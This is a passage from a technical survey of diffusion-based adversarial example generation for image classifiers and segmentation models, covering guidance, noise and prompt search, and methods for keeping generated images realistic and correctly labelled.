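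Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also compared guidance with generating a large pool of pictures and keeping the most uncertain ones. Guidance reached a higher accuracy with about a fifth of the compute. Both methods raised accuracy up to a point and then lowered it, probably because the most uncertain pictures include harmful outliers. A simplified mathematical model, in which a linear classifier trains only on points near a decision boundary, predicts the same rise and fall.

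This differs from what Wong and Kolter found with their learned corruptions, where codes found by search did no better than random ones on ordinary accuracy. Their corruptions formed a narrow family that random sampling could cover. A text-to-image model can generate a far wider range of images, and most of its images for "school bus" show a typical school bus that the classifier has already learned.

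The gains are relative to other synthetic data. The best ImageNet classifier trained on synthetic pictures, from a longer run with 9.1 million of them, scored 55.1% on real validation photographs, while a classifier trained on 1.3 million real photographs scored 82.6%. The synthetic-data classifier scored higher on renditions such as cartoons and paintings (57.2% to 44.6%) and on sketches (36.0% to 32.5%). The experiments did not include adversarial attacks, so they measure only accuracy. They also don't show how much guided pictures would add to a real training set.

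### Guiding LiDAR scans

LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser pulses. A range image stores those distances in a grid, with one row per vertical angle and one column per horizontal angle, so image networks can process them. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) applies guidance to range images of 64 by 1,024 pixels from SemanticKITTI, a driving dataset with a class label for every point. The targets are two segmentation networks, CENet and RangeNet++.

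Their generator is a latent diffusion model that draws a scan to fit a given label map, and the label map then serves as the correct answer. For the first half of 50 DDIM steps they leave it alone, so that the layout of the scene can settle. From then on, after each step, they decode the current latent z into a range image, run CENet on it, average the loss over all labelled pixels and push the latent along the gradient g:

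$$z \leftarrow z + s\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

Starting the steering late replaces the estimate of the finished image, since CENet can partly interpret a half-denoised scan. Dividing by the length of g makes every push the same length, so s differs slightly from the λ in the derivation, where the push shrinks as the loss gets flatter.

Each guided scan is paired with an unguided scan made from the same noise and label map, which isolates the effect of guidance. The table shows how much lower mIoU was on the guided scans than on their unguided pairs. The guidance used gradients from CENet, not RangeNet++. FRID is a version of FID for range images, and the unguided scans scored 106.9 on it. SegPGD is the pixel attack by Gu and colleagues.

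| Attack | CENet drop | RangeNet++ drop | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, s = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guidance, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guidance, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, limit 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

Bouras and colleagues point to the second and fourth rows, where guidance transfers to RangeNet++ much better at similar realism. In the last row, however, SegPGD with a slightly larger limit does more damage to both networks than guidance at any strength, and its FRID barely changes. Either faint noise is the better attack here, or FRID doesn't detect it. Bouras and colleagues show scans on which the strongest SegPGD setting leaves visible noise and guidance does not.

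A bigger problem for training is that both networks segmented the generated scans poorly even without guidance. CENet's mIoU was 9.19% and RangeNet++'s was 18.91%. Bouras and colleagues explain that both networks learned from real scans. But that means the generated scans look wrong, do not match their label maps, or both, so the pairs would make doubtful training data. The study does not test this, because both networks stayed frozen throughout. A 2026 comparison on medical images does test guided samples as training data for segmentation.

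### How guided samples leave the manifold

The term λ∇L is the same gradient that PGD follows, and the derivation does not remove the component that points off the manifold. The score is supposed to counteract that component, and how well it does so depends on how tightly the generator confines its images to the manifold.

The earlier two-input classifier, with its score of x₁ + 10x₂, illustrates this. Natural inputs have x₂ = 0, but no generator is perfect, so suppose its outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 along x₁ and 0.1 along x₂. Suppose also that the label is +1 and that the loss rises by one whenever the score falls by one, so the loss gradient is (−1, −10). Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(λL) shifts its mean by λ times the variance times the gradient, which is −λ along x₁ and −0.1λ along x₂. The shift in x₂ is a tenth as long, but the classifier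 multiplies it by ten, so half of the fall in the score comes from leaving the manifold, through a change too small to notice. With a generator ten times more precise along x₂, that share drops to about 1%.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, point out that such drift also makes the attack exploit one network's peculiarities, because the decision boundaries of different networks agree less off the manifold. Their remedy, which resembles Diff-PGD, is to pass the image through a filter before computing the loss. The filter can be anything from simple resizing to a latent diffusion model.

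Chen and colleagues expected denoising to remove the conspicuous part of the attack, because a diffusion model has learned to remove noise. Dai and colleagues reply that the attack then has to push harder, which damages the image. But their own method, AdvDiff, produced noisy textures with s = 10. The last steps are the riskiest, since little or no denoising follows them. In the LiDAR method, the final push comes after the last denoising step and is as long as all the others.

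Purification gives a rough idea of how much of a guided attack is hidden noise. Dai and colleagues put DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, in front of ResNet-50. The success rate of AutoAttack, a pure pixel attack, fell from 95.1% to 22.2%. AdvDiffuser's rate fell almost as far, from 95.4% to 28.9%, and targeted AdvDiff's fell from 99.8% to 41.6%. Untargeted AdvDiff held up best, at 75.2%. Light cleaning should have changed little if the classifier had been failing on the visible content of these pictures. Purifiers also erase some genuine fine texture, so the test somewhat overstates the drift. Still, well over half of the successful AdvDiffuser and targeted AdvDiff attacks seem to depend on detail that a denoiser treats as noise.

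## Optimising the noise and text a diffusion model starts from

Adversarial guidance changes the image between denoising steps, and the last changes can leave noise that no later step removes. The alternative is to run the sampler as designed and change only its inputs, which in a text-to-image model are the starting noise and the prompt. The search works like the GAN searches described earlier, except that the decoder is now a chain of perhaps 50 denoising steps, so each attempt takes far more computation.

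### Finding the noise behind a photograph

To vary a labelled photograph, the search first needs the noise that the sampler would turn into that photograph. As *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) explains, the DDIM update is a numerical solution of a differential equation, which can be followed in either direction if the steps are small. DDIM inversion therefore starts from z₀, the photograph's encoding in a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, and steps towards more noise. With the update's two formulas combined into one, each step is

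$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,z_t + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}-1}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

An exact reversal would use the noise the network predicts for z_{t+1}, but z_{t+1} is what we are trying to find. Inversion uses the prediction for z_t instead. This assumes, as stated in *DIA* (2025), that the predicted noise barely changes between neighbouring steps.

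In the earlier DDIM example, a pixel went from 1.1 at ᾱ = 0.36 to 1.0 at ᾱ = 0.64, with a predicted noise of 1.0. Inversion has to take it from 1.0 back to 1.1. The formula gives 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.35 × ε̂, where ε̂ is the noise the network predicts for the cleaner image. The result is 1.1 if ε̂ is also 1.0, but if ε̂ is 0.9, inversion ends at 1.065, and sampling from there with a predicted noise of 1.0 returns 0.953 instead of 1.0.

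### Why guidance spoils the reconstruction

Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023) report in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* that these small errors are negligible for models without a prompt. Text-to-image models usually run with classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the prompted prediction by the guidance scale ω and the unprompted one by 1 − ω, then adds the two. At Stable Diffusion's default scale of 7.5, for example, errors of 0.02 in the prompted prediction and 0.01 in the unprompted one would give an error of 7.5 × 0.02 − 6.5 × 0.01 = 0.085 in the guided prediction. The next step starts from the wrong latent, so the errors build up.

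Inverting with guidance switched on produces visible artefacts, and the noise it finds may no longer look Gaussian. Inverting at ω = 1 gives better noise, but sampling from that noise at ω = 7.5 drifts away from the photograph. Mokady and colleagues correct the drift at every step with null-text optimisation:

1. Invert the photograph at ω = 1 and store all the intermediate latents, z*₀ to z*_T.
2. Start sampling from z*_T at ω = 7.5.
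3. At each step t, adjust the empty prompt's embedding ∅ₜ (the list of vectors that represents it inside the model) by gradient descent until the sampler's next latent is close to the stored one.
4. Move to the latent that the sampler actually produces, and repeat with the next step.

The third step minimises

$$\big\lVert z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, C)\big\rVert^2$$

where z̄ₜ is the sampler's current latent and C is the embedding of the real prompt. The model's weights and the real prompt stay unchanged. On 100 captioned photographs, ten gradient steps per denoising step brought the reconstruction close to that of the autoencoder alone, which is the practical ceiling. Half as many gradient steps already gave a good result, in about a minute on an A100 graphics card. A single embedding shared by all the denoising steps worked much less well.

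*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) skips this optimisation by setting ∅ₜ = C. Because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to one, the guided prediction then equals the prompted one. The stored latents came from the prompted prediction alone, so the sampler will follow them. In the published version, Miyake (2025) reports visually equivalent reconstructions at more than 30 times the speed.

### Searching for a better starting noise

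Two attacks from May 2023 used inversion to fool classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) credits one of them, DiffAttack, as the first to craft adversarial examples with a diffusion model. DiffAttack's search disrupts the diffusion model's attention between image and caption while preserving the attention patterns that maintain the image's structure.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, presented the other one, called Adversarial Content Attack (ACA). It captions the photograph automatically, inverts it and runs null-text optimisation. It then keeps all the text embeddings fixed and looks for a small change δ to the starting noise:

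$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} L\big(f(\Omega(z_T+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Ω stands for the whole sampler, including the decoder, and f is the target classifier. The search is PGD with momentum, which means that each update also remembers earlier gradients:

$$g_k = \mu\,g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_{z_T} L}{\lVert\nabla_{z_T} L\rVert_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \Pi_\kappa\big(\delta_{k-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_k)\big)$$

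Chen, Li and colleagues use ten iterations with κ = 0.1, η = 0.04 and μ = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1, so each number in it can move by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. A number that keeps moving in the same direction has moved 0.04 after one iteration and 0.08 after two, and it reaches the limit of 0.1 on the third.

### The cost of differentiating through 50 steps

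The search needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the starting noise. The loss depends on that noise through every step in between, so the chain rule gives a long product:

$$\nabla_{z_T} L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}$$

Ten attack iterations of 50 denoising steps each require 500 steps per image. Guidance requires two predictions per step, so the denoising network runs 1,000 times. An exact gradient also requires a backward pass through the whole chain, which means storing the network's internal results for all 50 steps or recomputing them.

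Chen, Li and colleagues avoid the backward pass with a shortcut they call skip gradient. A sampling step has the same form as the inversion formula, with t − 1 in place of t + 1. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;I + c_t\,\frac{\partial\tilde\epsilon}{\partial z_t}$$

where I is the identity matrix and cₜ is the factor that multiplies the predicted noise. If we treat the predicted noise, and so the score, as a constant, the second term vanishes. Each factor is then a simple ratio, and neighbouring ratios cancel:

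$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}{\bar\alpha_T}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{T-2}}{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}}\cdots\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_0}{\bar\alpha_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_0}{\bar\alpha_T}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_T}}$$

The last step uses ᾱ₀ = 1, since a clean image has no noise. For Stable Diffusion the result is about 14.58. The gradient at the starting noise is therefore approximately 14.58 times the gradient at the finished latent, which can be computed with a single backward pass through the decoder and classifier. The factor of 14.58 doesn't matter in ACA, because the update normalises the gradient and keeps only its sign. In effect, ACA moves each number in the starting noise up or down according to the sign of the gradient for the same number in the finished latent.

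The shortcut ignores how the denoising network responds to changes in its input. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels are always equal in natural images. An ideal denoiser gives both the same value, which depends on the sum of their starting noise. Suppose also that the loss rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 1 for each unit in the second. Raising either noise value brightens both pixels and increases the loss overall, so following the exact gradient raises both noise values. The shortcut raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount, which leaves their sum, and therefore the image, unchanged.

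A wrong direction of this kind wastes an iteration but does not make the picture less realistic, because the sampler still runs in full. This means the attack still needs the 500 forward steps. ACA took 125 seconds per image on an A100, compared with 0.4 to 19 seconds for eight older unrestricted attacks. About half of that time went to inversion and half to the search. At that speed, one pass over a training set of 50,000 photographs would take 72 days on one A100, and adversarial training normally needs fresh examples as the model changes. Chen, Li and colleagues estimate that faster samplers could cut the time to about 6 seconds per image.

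*SCA* (2024) replaces DDIM inversion, which is only approximate, with DDPM inversion. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) starts from DDIM inversion but doesn't need access to the target model's gradients, which it estimates from the model's outputs on repeated queries. It then combines inversion with steering by adding a bounded change after each denoising step. The Adversariality Miner, a method for medical segmentation, learns to pick the starting noise.

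### What the noise search achieves

Chen, Li and colleagues attacked one network at a time and tested the resulting images on nine others. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the most successful of the eight older attacks in the last column.

| Attacked network | ACA, same network | ACA, nine others | Best older attack, nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 89.8 | 56.9 | 40.9 |
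| MobileNet-v2 | 93.1 | 54.4 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.3 | 59.5 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B | 87.7 | 58.7 | 36.2 |

On average, the ten networks misclassified 6.8% of the unaltered photographs and 7.4% of the photographs after inversion and reconstruction without an attack. Reconstruction therefore added almost no error, whereas SPADE's pictures lowered a segmentation model's score even before any search began.

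ACA is weaker than an older attack called ACE against the network being targeted, which ACE fooled about 99% of the time. Against other networks ACA is much stronger on average, although another older attack, NCF, does slightly better against a few of them. For example, when both attacked ResNet-50, NCF's images fooled MobileNet-v2 71.2% of the time and ACA's 69.3%. ACA's images also fooled three networks that had been adversarially trained on pixel noise between 54% and 62% of the time. Putting the purifier DiffPure in front of one of these networks raised the success rate slightly, from 59.8% to 63.7%. Guided attacks lost much of their success under purification, but the two tests are not equivalent, because ACA's images were made against ViT-B and tested on another network. Hidden noise that exploited only ViT-B would mostly have failed before purification.

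When many networks misclassify the same image, the cause is unlikely to be one network's quirks. However, the image may no longer show the labelled object, in which case a good classifier should reject the original label. Chen, Li and colleagues show examples in which ACA recoloured the sky behind a hot-air balloon or reshaped a strawberry, but they acknowledge that it sometimes alters the main subject, perhaps because the automatic caption described the photograph poorly.

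Their image-quality scores measure how attractive a picture is, so they can't show whether its label is still correct. ACA's images beat the original photographs on all five scores, for example by 5.54 to 5.15 on one called NIMA. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that this is because such scores often learn from aesthetic ratings, and some of the rated photographs had been retouched.

They used the images only for attacks. *ASAM* (Li, Xiao and Tang, 2024) uses the same method, with a tighter limit of 0.02 on the noise, to make training images for a segmentation model.

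### Changing the text: Prompt2Perturb

A search can also leave the noise random and change the text embedding. *SCA* argues against this because the text embedding holds much of the picture's meaning, so disturbing it can change what the picture shows. Methods that search over text handle this risk in different ways.

Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, attack classifiers that sort breast ultrasound images into benign, malignant and, in one dataset, normal. They use Stable Diffusion without retraining it on ultrasound. Each of 500 iterations works as follows:

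1. Encode the ultrasound image and add a small, random amount of noise, corresponding to at most step 50 of 1,000.
2. Have the diffusion model predict that noise, given a prompt such as "ultrasound image of malignant tumor in breast".
3. Use the prediction to estimate the clean image in a single step, then decode and classify it.
4. Adjust the text side of the model to raise the classifier's loss, while keeping the noise prediction accurate.

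The one-step estimate removes the long chain, so the gradient passes through the denoising network only once. Medghalchi and colleagues say their method updates text embeddings, but their algorithm updates the text encoder that produces them.

With so little noise, the text can change only fine detail, which limits the risk that the model will draw a different tumour. Medghalchi and colleagues argue that such changes resemble real differences between scans, because the frequency and angle of the ultrasound probe also affect fine detail. But edges and texture can matter for the diagnosis, so even small changes could affect it.

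They tested three classifiers on three datasets of 780, 1,875 and 163 images. The next table gives the lowest and highest values among the three classifiers for this method and for Diff-PGD, which runs PGD through a short denoising pass.

| Dataset | Prompt2Perturb success | Diff-PGD success | Prompt2Perturb FID | Diff-PGD FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | 96–98% | 74–100% | 43–48 | 80–117 |
| BUS-BRA | 74–94% | 75–100% | 38–59 | 89–100 |
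| UDIAT | 76–97% | 77–100% | 20–27 | 32–81 |

Diff-PGD fooled two of the three classifiers every time on every dataset, but its images were further from the originals by FID. The FID values are rough because the image sets are small and the score relies on a network trained on ordinary photographs. Medghalchi and colleagues report no ratings by radiologists.

The search took 178 seconds per image on an older graphics card. Limiting the noise to step 20 cut this to 98 seconds but lowered the success rate on BUSI from 97% to 83% for one classifier. Medghalchi and colleagues did not retrain the classifiers on the images, so the experiment does not measure the images' value as training data. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses learned text conditioning in a similar way and tests whether adversarial training defends against the resulting images.

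### Searching for prompts to make training data

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, do train on the images. They search for a prompt that produces many images that are difficult for the target model, so they don't need a separate search for each image.

Real words are hard to search because they can't change gradually. Yeo and colleagues therefore invent five or ten placeholder words and optimise their embeddings w directly:

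$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim g(y,\,c_w)}\; L(f(\tilde x), y)$$

Here c_w is the prompt built from the placeholders, and the generator g produces an image x̃ from the prompt and the label y. They backpropagate through the denoising chain but shorten it to five steps during the search, which they also found more stable.

The label y comes from a real training image. For depth estimation (predicting how far away each pixel is), the diffusion model uses ControlNet, an added network that makes it follow a spatial input, here a depth map. For animal classification, the model repaints the background and keeps the animal's pixels.

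Even so, the search can raise the loss by producing images that don't match their labels. Some images stopped matching their depth maps. In wildlife images, the generator added a second animal to the background, such as an elephant beside a giraffe. For depth, Yeo and colleagues stop the search once the loss reaches a threshold. They can also start denoising from a noised version of the real photograph (SDEdit). For wildlife, they replace the loss with the classifier's uncertainty, as Deliberate Practice does, so the search gains less by adding a clearly visible elephant.

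Most of a model's weaknesses may be irrelevant to the setting where it will be used. A second version of the method, guided adversarial prompts, therefore also uses CLIP to steer the images towards a description or unlabelled photographs of that setting.

### Results on birds, wildlife and depth

In the Waterbirds dataset, the training images show waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land, while the test images contain every combination. Adversarial prompts alone did no better than the plain prompt "nature", and did worse when Yeo and colleagues added more images. The images from these prompts fooled the classifier but looked unlike the test images. Guided adversarial prompts tended to produce the combinations missing from the training set, and gave the best accuracy when there were few generated images.

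The wildlife experiment used photographs from automatic cameras, with seven classes and two test locations absent from the training set. Yeo and colleagues added 2,224 generated images to that set. A ResNet-50 classifier reached 72.9% accuracy when the images were generated with a plain prompt and 84.0% when they were generated with guided adversarial prompts. Part of that gain must come from the guidance, which used 64 unlabelled photographs from each test location by day and by night.

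Yeo and colleagues also swapped the generated data between classifiers. Images based on ResNet's errors and those based on a vision transformer's (ViT's) helped ResNet about equally, at 84.0% and 83.9%. The ViT reached 77.2% with images based on its own errors but only 72.6% with images based on ResNet's, slightly below the 73.1% it got with the plain prompt. They conclude that data made for one model can help another, but their figures support this only for ResNet.

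The depth experiment includes a better control, which uses prompts made of random embeddings to add variety without a search. The table gives one network's depth error multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The 3D corruptions depend on the shape of the scene, and Replica is a separate dataset of indoor scenes.

| Extra training images | Unaltered | Corrupted | 3D-corrupted | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
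| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Prompt "room" | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random prompts | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| Adversarial prompts with SDEdit | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |

Random prompts did not reduce the error on ordinary corruptions, so the whole gain there came from the search. On 3D corruptions, random prompts alone gave about three-quarters of the best improvement. With a second depth network, searched prompts also did better than random ones on both kinds of corruption.

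The search improved the network's performance under changed conditions but worsened it on unaltered images from its original dataset, where the error was 10% higher in the last row than in the first. None of these experiments tested the models against a deliberate attack.

Repeating the cycle of search, generation and training eight times worked no better than running it once with the same total number of prompts and images. Deliberate Practice repeats the cycle, but it trains a classifier from scratch, while Yeo and colleagues fine-tune a model that already works.

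Yeo and colleagues could not extend the method to segmentation because the version of ControlNet that takes segmentation masks did not follow the masks accurately enough for its images to be useful as training data.

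## Checking realism and keeping labels correct

A generated image can help improve accuracy on natural data only if it looks like real data and its label is still correct. An image can meet one condition without the other. For example, a clear photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is realistic but mislabelled, and adding PGD noise to a photograph of a cat makes it unrealistic even though the label is still correct.

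### Why high loss favours wrong labels

Wrong labels produce high losses, as the earlier example of a shifted square showed, so a search can select mislabelled images over the model's real mistakes. Suppose it starts from a handwritten 3, keeps the label "3" and finds two candidates. One is an oddly slanted 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8. The classifier gives "3" a probability of 40%, so the loss is 0.92. The other candidate has turned into a clean 5, which the classifier identifies correctly. Here "3" gets a probability of only 1%, so the loss is 4.6 and the search selects the 5. A better classifier makes the problem worse, because it makes fewer real mistakes and gives "3" an even lower probability for the 5. If that probability falls to 0.1%, the loss rises to 6.9.

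A mask can be wrong for part of an image. *Adversarial Supervision Makes Layout-to-Image Diffusion Models Thrive* (Li, Keuper and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture in which ControlNet painted trees where the mask is labelled "sky". Suppose such trees cover 10% of an image, and the segmentation model correctly recognises them, so it assigns "sky" a probability of 1% at each of their pixels. The trees then add 0.46 to the average loss. In another image, whose mask is correct, the model misses a pedestrian who covers 1% of the pixels, assigning "person" a probability of 1% at each. The pedestrian adds only 0.046. The search would therefore select the image with the wrong mask, although the missed pedestrian is the mistake worth training on.

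### Limits on the latent change

Limiting how far the latent code can move assumes that images with nearby codes have the same label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no simple distance can guarantee this. If we had a distance under which every image was closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, we could classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest example, with only one labelled example per class. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. This applies to any measure of similarity, including distance between latent codes.

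A limit on the size of changes still keeps labels correct if it is below the smallest change that alters the label. But this threshold varies by image, so a limit low enough for the image with the lowest threshold rules out many harmless variations of the others.

Tramèr and colleagues also studied the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, an input whose true label changes while the model's answer stays the same. They call it an invariance adversarial example. To make one from an MNIST digit, their algorithm slightly rotates and shifts training images from other classes, finds the one closest to the digit, and makes the digit more like it within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

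| Permitted change (brightness from 0 to 1) | Method | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to a few pixels, typically 25 of 784 | Algorithm | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 at every pixel | Algorithm | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 at every pixel | By hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 at every pixel | Algorithm | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 at every pixel | By hand | 88% |

Stutz and colleagues used the same limit of 0.3 for their PGD attack. PGD is not designed to change the true label, so it probably changes it less often, but the limit alone does not prevent this.

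One of the classifiers came with a proof that its accuracy stays at 87% or more under any pixel changes of up to 0.4. On the algorithm's examples at that limit, the classifier's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes the original label is still right after the pixels change.

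Adversarial training with fixed labels can make a classifier keep its old answer when the correct label has changed. Among the algorithm's examples at a limit of 0.3 that did change label, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 33%, while one trained on PGD examples at the same limit agreed on none. Agreement fell as the training limit rose. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but classifiers trained with large limits still did worse than the ordinary one. A search for high loss cannot find these mistakes, because a model that keeps its old answer has a low loss under the old label.

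### Separate generators and the topology of the latent space

Training one generator per class relies on each generator producing only examples of its own class. Stutz and colleagues found that separate generators kept labels correct where a shared generator did not, and this difference has a topological explanation.

Suppose natural data take only the values −1 and +1, one for each class, and a generator G maps a normally distributed latent code z to a number. If G is continuous and outputs both −1 and +1, it must also output values between them, such as 0, which are not natural data. These outputs are rarer when G changes more steeply between the classes. If G(z) is 10z, cut off at −1 and +1, about 8% of codes give an in-between value, compared with 0.8% for 100z. But with 100z, moving the code by 0.02 can switch the class completely, so a limit on the latent change is less effective at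 keeping the label correct.

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove a general version. They count the separate pieces of the region where a distribution's density exceeds a threshold. If the data lie in several well-separated pieces and the latent codes come from a mixture of fewer Gaussians than there are pieces, no continuous generator can produce the right number of pieces. Some of its outputs must be fairly likely under the generator but very unlikely in real data. A standard GAN or VAE draws its codes from a single Gaussian, so the result applies whenever it has to cover several separate classes.

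They tested this on points in the plane arranged as half-moons, spirals or circles. Generators with one Gaussian too few connected the classes with bridges of unrealistic points. Generators with one Gaussian per class, each trained on its own class, generally kept them apart. But a class can have several separate pieces. Some people write a 7 with a crossbar and some without, and a generator that starts from a single Gaussian may also draw partial crossbars that nobody writes.

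DDIM also maps a single Gaussian continuously to images, and diffusion models can produce samples that fall between clusters of training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Among 100 million generated numbers, some fell in the gaps, where there was no training data. The true score changes abruptly between clusters, but the network learns a smooth approximation. In another experiment, each training picture contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, yet the model sometimes drew the same shape twice. A model trained on photographs of hands drew extra fingers.

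Deterministic sampling makes this worse. According to *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026), DDIM can get stuck midway between two clusters, whereas the random noise in DDPM helps samples escape. Adding a few random steps at the end reduces the problem. A search over the starting noise would have to keep the noise in those steps fixed, or the same starting noise would give a different image each time.

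A single diffusion model that takes the class as an input can replace separate generators for each class. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025), models that received the cluster as an input fitted grids of up to 900 clusters well, while models without that input got worse as the number of clusters grew.

### How ControlNet follows a mask

Segmentation cannot use one generator per label, because almost every mask is different, so the generator has to take the mask as an input. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which adds this kind of input to a diffusion model trained on billions of images without damaging what the model has learned.

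ControlNet freezes the original network and makes a trainable copy of some of its blocks. If a frozen block F with weights Θ turns features x into F(x; Θ), the combined block outputs

$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

where c is the encoded mask and Θ_c are the copy's weights, which start equal to Θ. Z₁ and Z₂ are "zero convolutions", layers that mix the feature channels at each position using weights and offsets that all start at zero. At the start of training the added term is therefore zero, and the network behaves exactly like the original. The zeros do not prevent learning. If a weight w multiplies an input of 2, the output is 2w, and the gradient for w depends on the 2 and not on w. After the first update, w is usually no longer zero and the copy starts to affect the image.

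Stable Diffusion's denoising network has 12 encoder blocks, a middle block and 12 decoder blocks. ControlNet copies the encoder and middle blocks and adds the copies' outputs to the original middle block's output and to the connections from encoder to decoder. A small network first shrinks the mask from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64. Training uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss and blanks out half the text prompts so the copy learns to infer the content from the mask.

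This loss doesn't measure whether the image matches the mask. The network learns to use the mask only because the layout helps it predict the noise. Zhang and colleagues generated images from ADE20K masks, segmented them with the OneFormer model and compared the results with the original masks. The IoU was 0.35 for ControlNet, between 0.21 and 0.32 for the other generators, and 0.58 for real photographs. Some of the gap between ControlNet and real photographs may come from OneFormer making more mistakes on generated images. Even so, 0.35 is low for methods such as ASAM, which rely on ControlNet to keep their masks correct.

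### A segmentation network as discriminator

Li, Keuper and colleagues add the missing check in ALDM. During training, they run a segmentation network on the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image. A fixed segmentation network did not work well because the generator learned to produce unrealistic, repetitive images that still scored a high mIoU.

ALDM therefore trains the segmentation network along with the generator, as a GAN trains its discriminator. For N classes, the network D has N + 1 outputs per pixel. It learns to assign each pixel of a real photograph to its correct class and each pixel of a generated image to the extra class, "fake". The generator's loss becomes

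$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{c=1}^{N}\gamma_c\sum_{i,j} y_{ijc}\,\log D(\hat x_0)_{ijc}\Big]$$

Here y_ijc is 1 if the mask assigns class c to pixel (i, j) and 0 otherwise, and γ_c gives rare classes more weight. The added term, which has weight λ = 0.1, is low only if a region marked "sky" looks both like sky and like part of a real photograph. A single estimate from a very noisy image is poor, so ALDM also runs several denoising steps in a row during training and checks the estimate after each one.

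To test the images as training data, Li, Keuper and colleagues trained the segmentation model HRNet on Cityscapes photographs plus street scenes generated from prompts describing the weather in the target dataset, ACDC. They then tested HRNet on ACDC, which shows real streets in bad conditions and was not used in training. The match column measures how closely the generated images match their masks. All figures except FID are mIoU in per cent.

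| Generated images | Match to mask | FID | HRNet on Cityscapes | HRNet on ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.47 | 41.48 |
| ControlNet | 55.2 | 57.1 | 71.54 | 51.31 |
| ALDM | 63.9 | 51.2 | 72.10 | 53.03 |

ControlNet with weather prompts gave most of the improvement on ACDC, nearly 10 points, even though its images matched their masks poorly. ALDM added 1.7 points, and only 0.6 with a second segmentation model. ALDM's closer match to the masks helped small objects more. On Cityscapes, training with ControlNet's images lowered IoU from 72.44 to 71.45 for people and from 67.96 to 67.37 for traffic signs, while training with ALDM's images raised them to 73.82 and 69.56. The experiments included no adversarial search or attack, so these results only cover accuracy on natural images.

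ALDM depends on its discriminator recognising what an image shows. If the discriminator misses the same pedestrians as the target model, it will penalise correct images of them, which are the images an adversarial search should find. ALDM also improves the generator before the search begins, so a search that changes the noise or prompt could still produce an image that doesn't match its mask. Li, Keuper and colleagues say that images may not match their masks when the prompt describes a rare scene.

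### Filters and human reviewers

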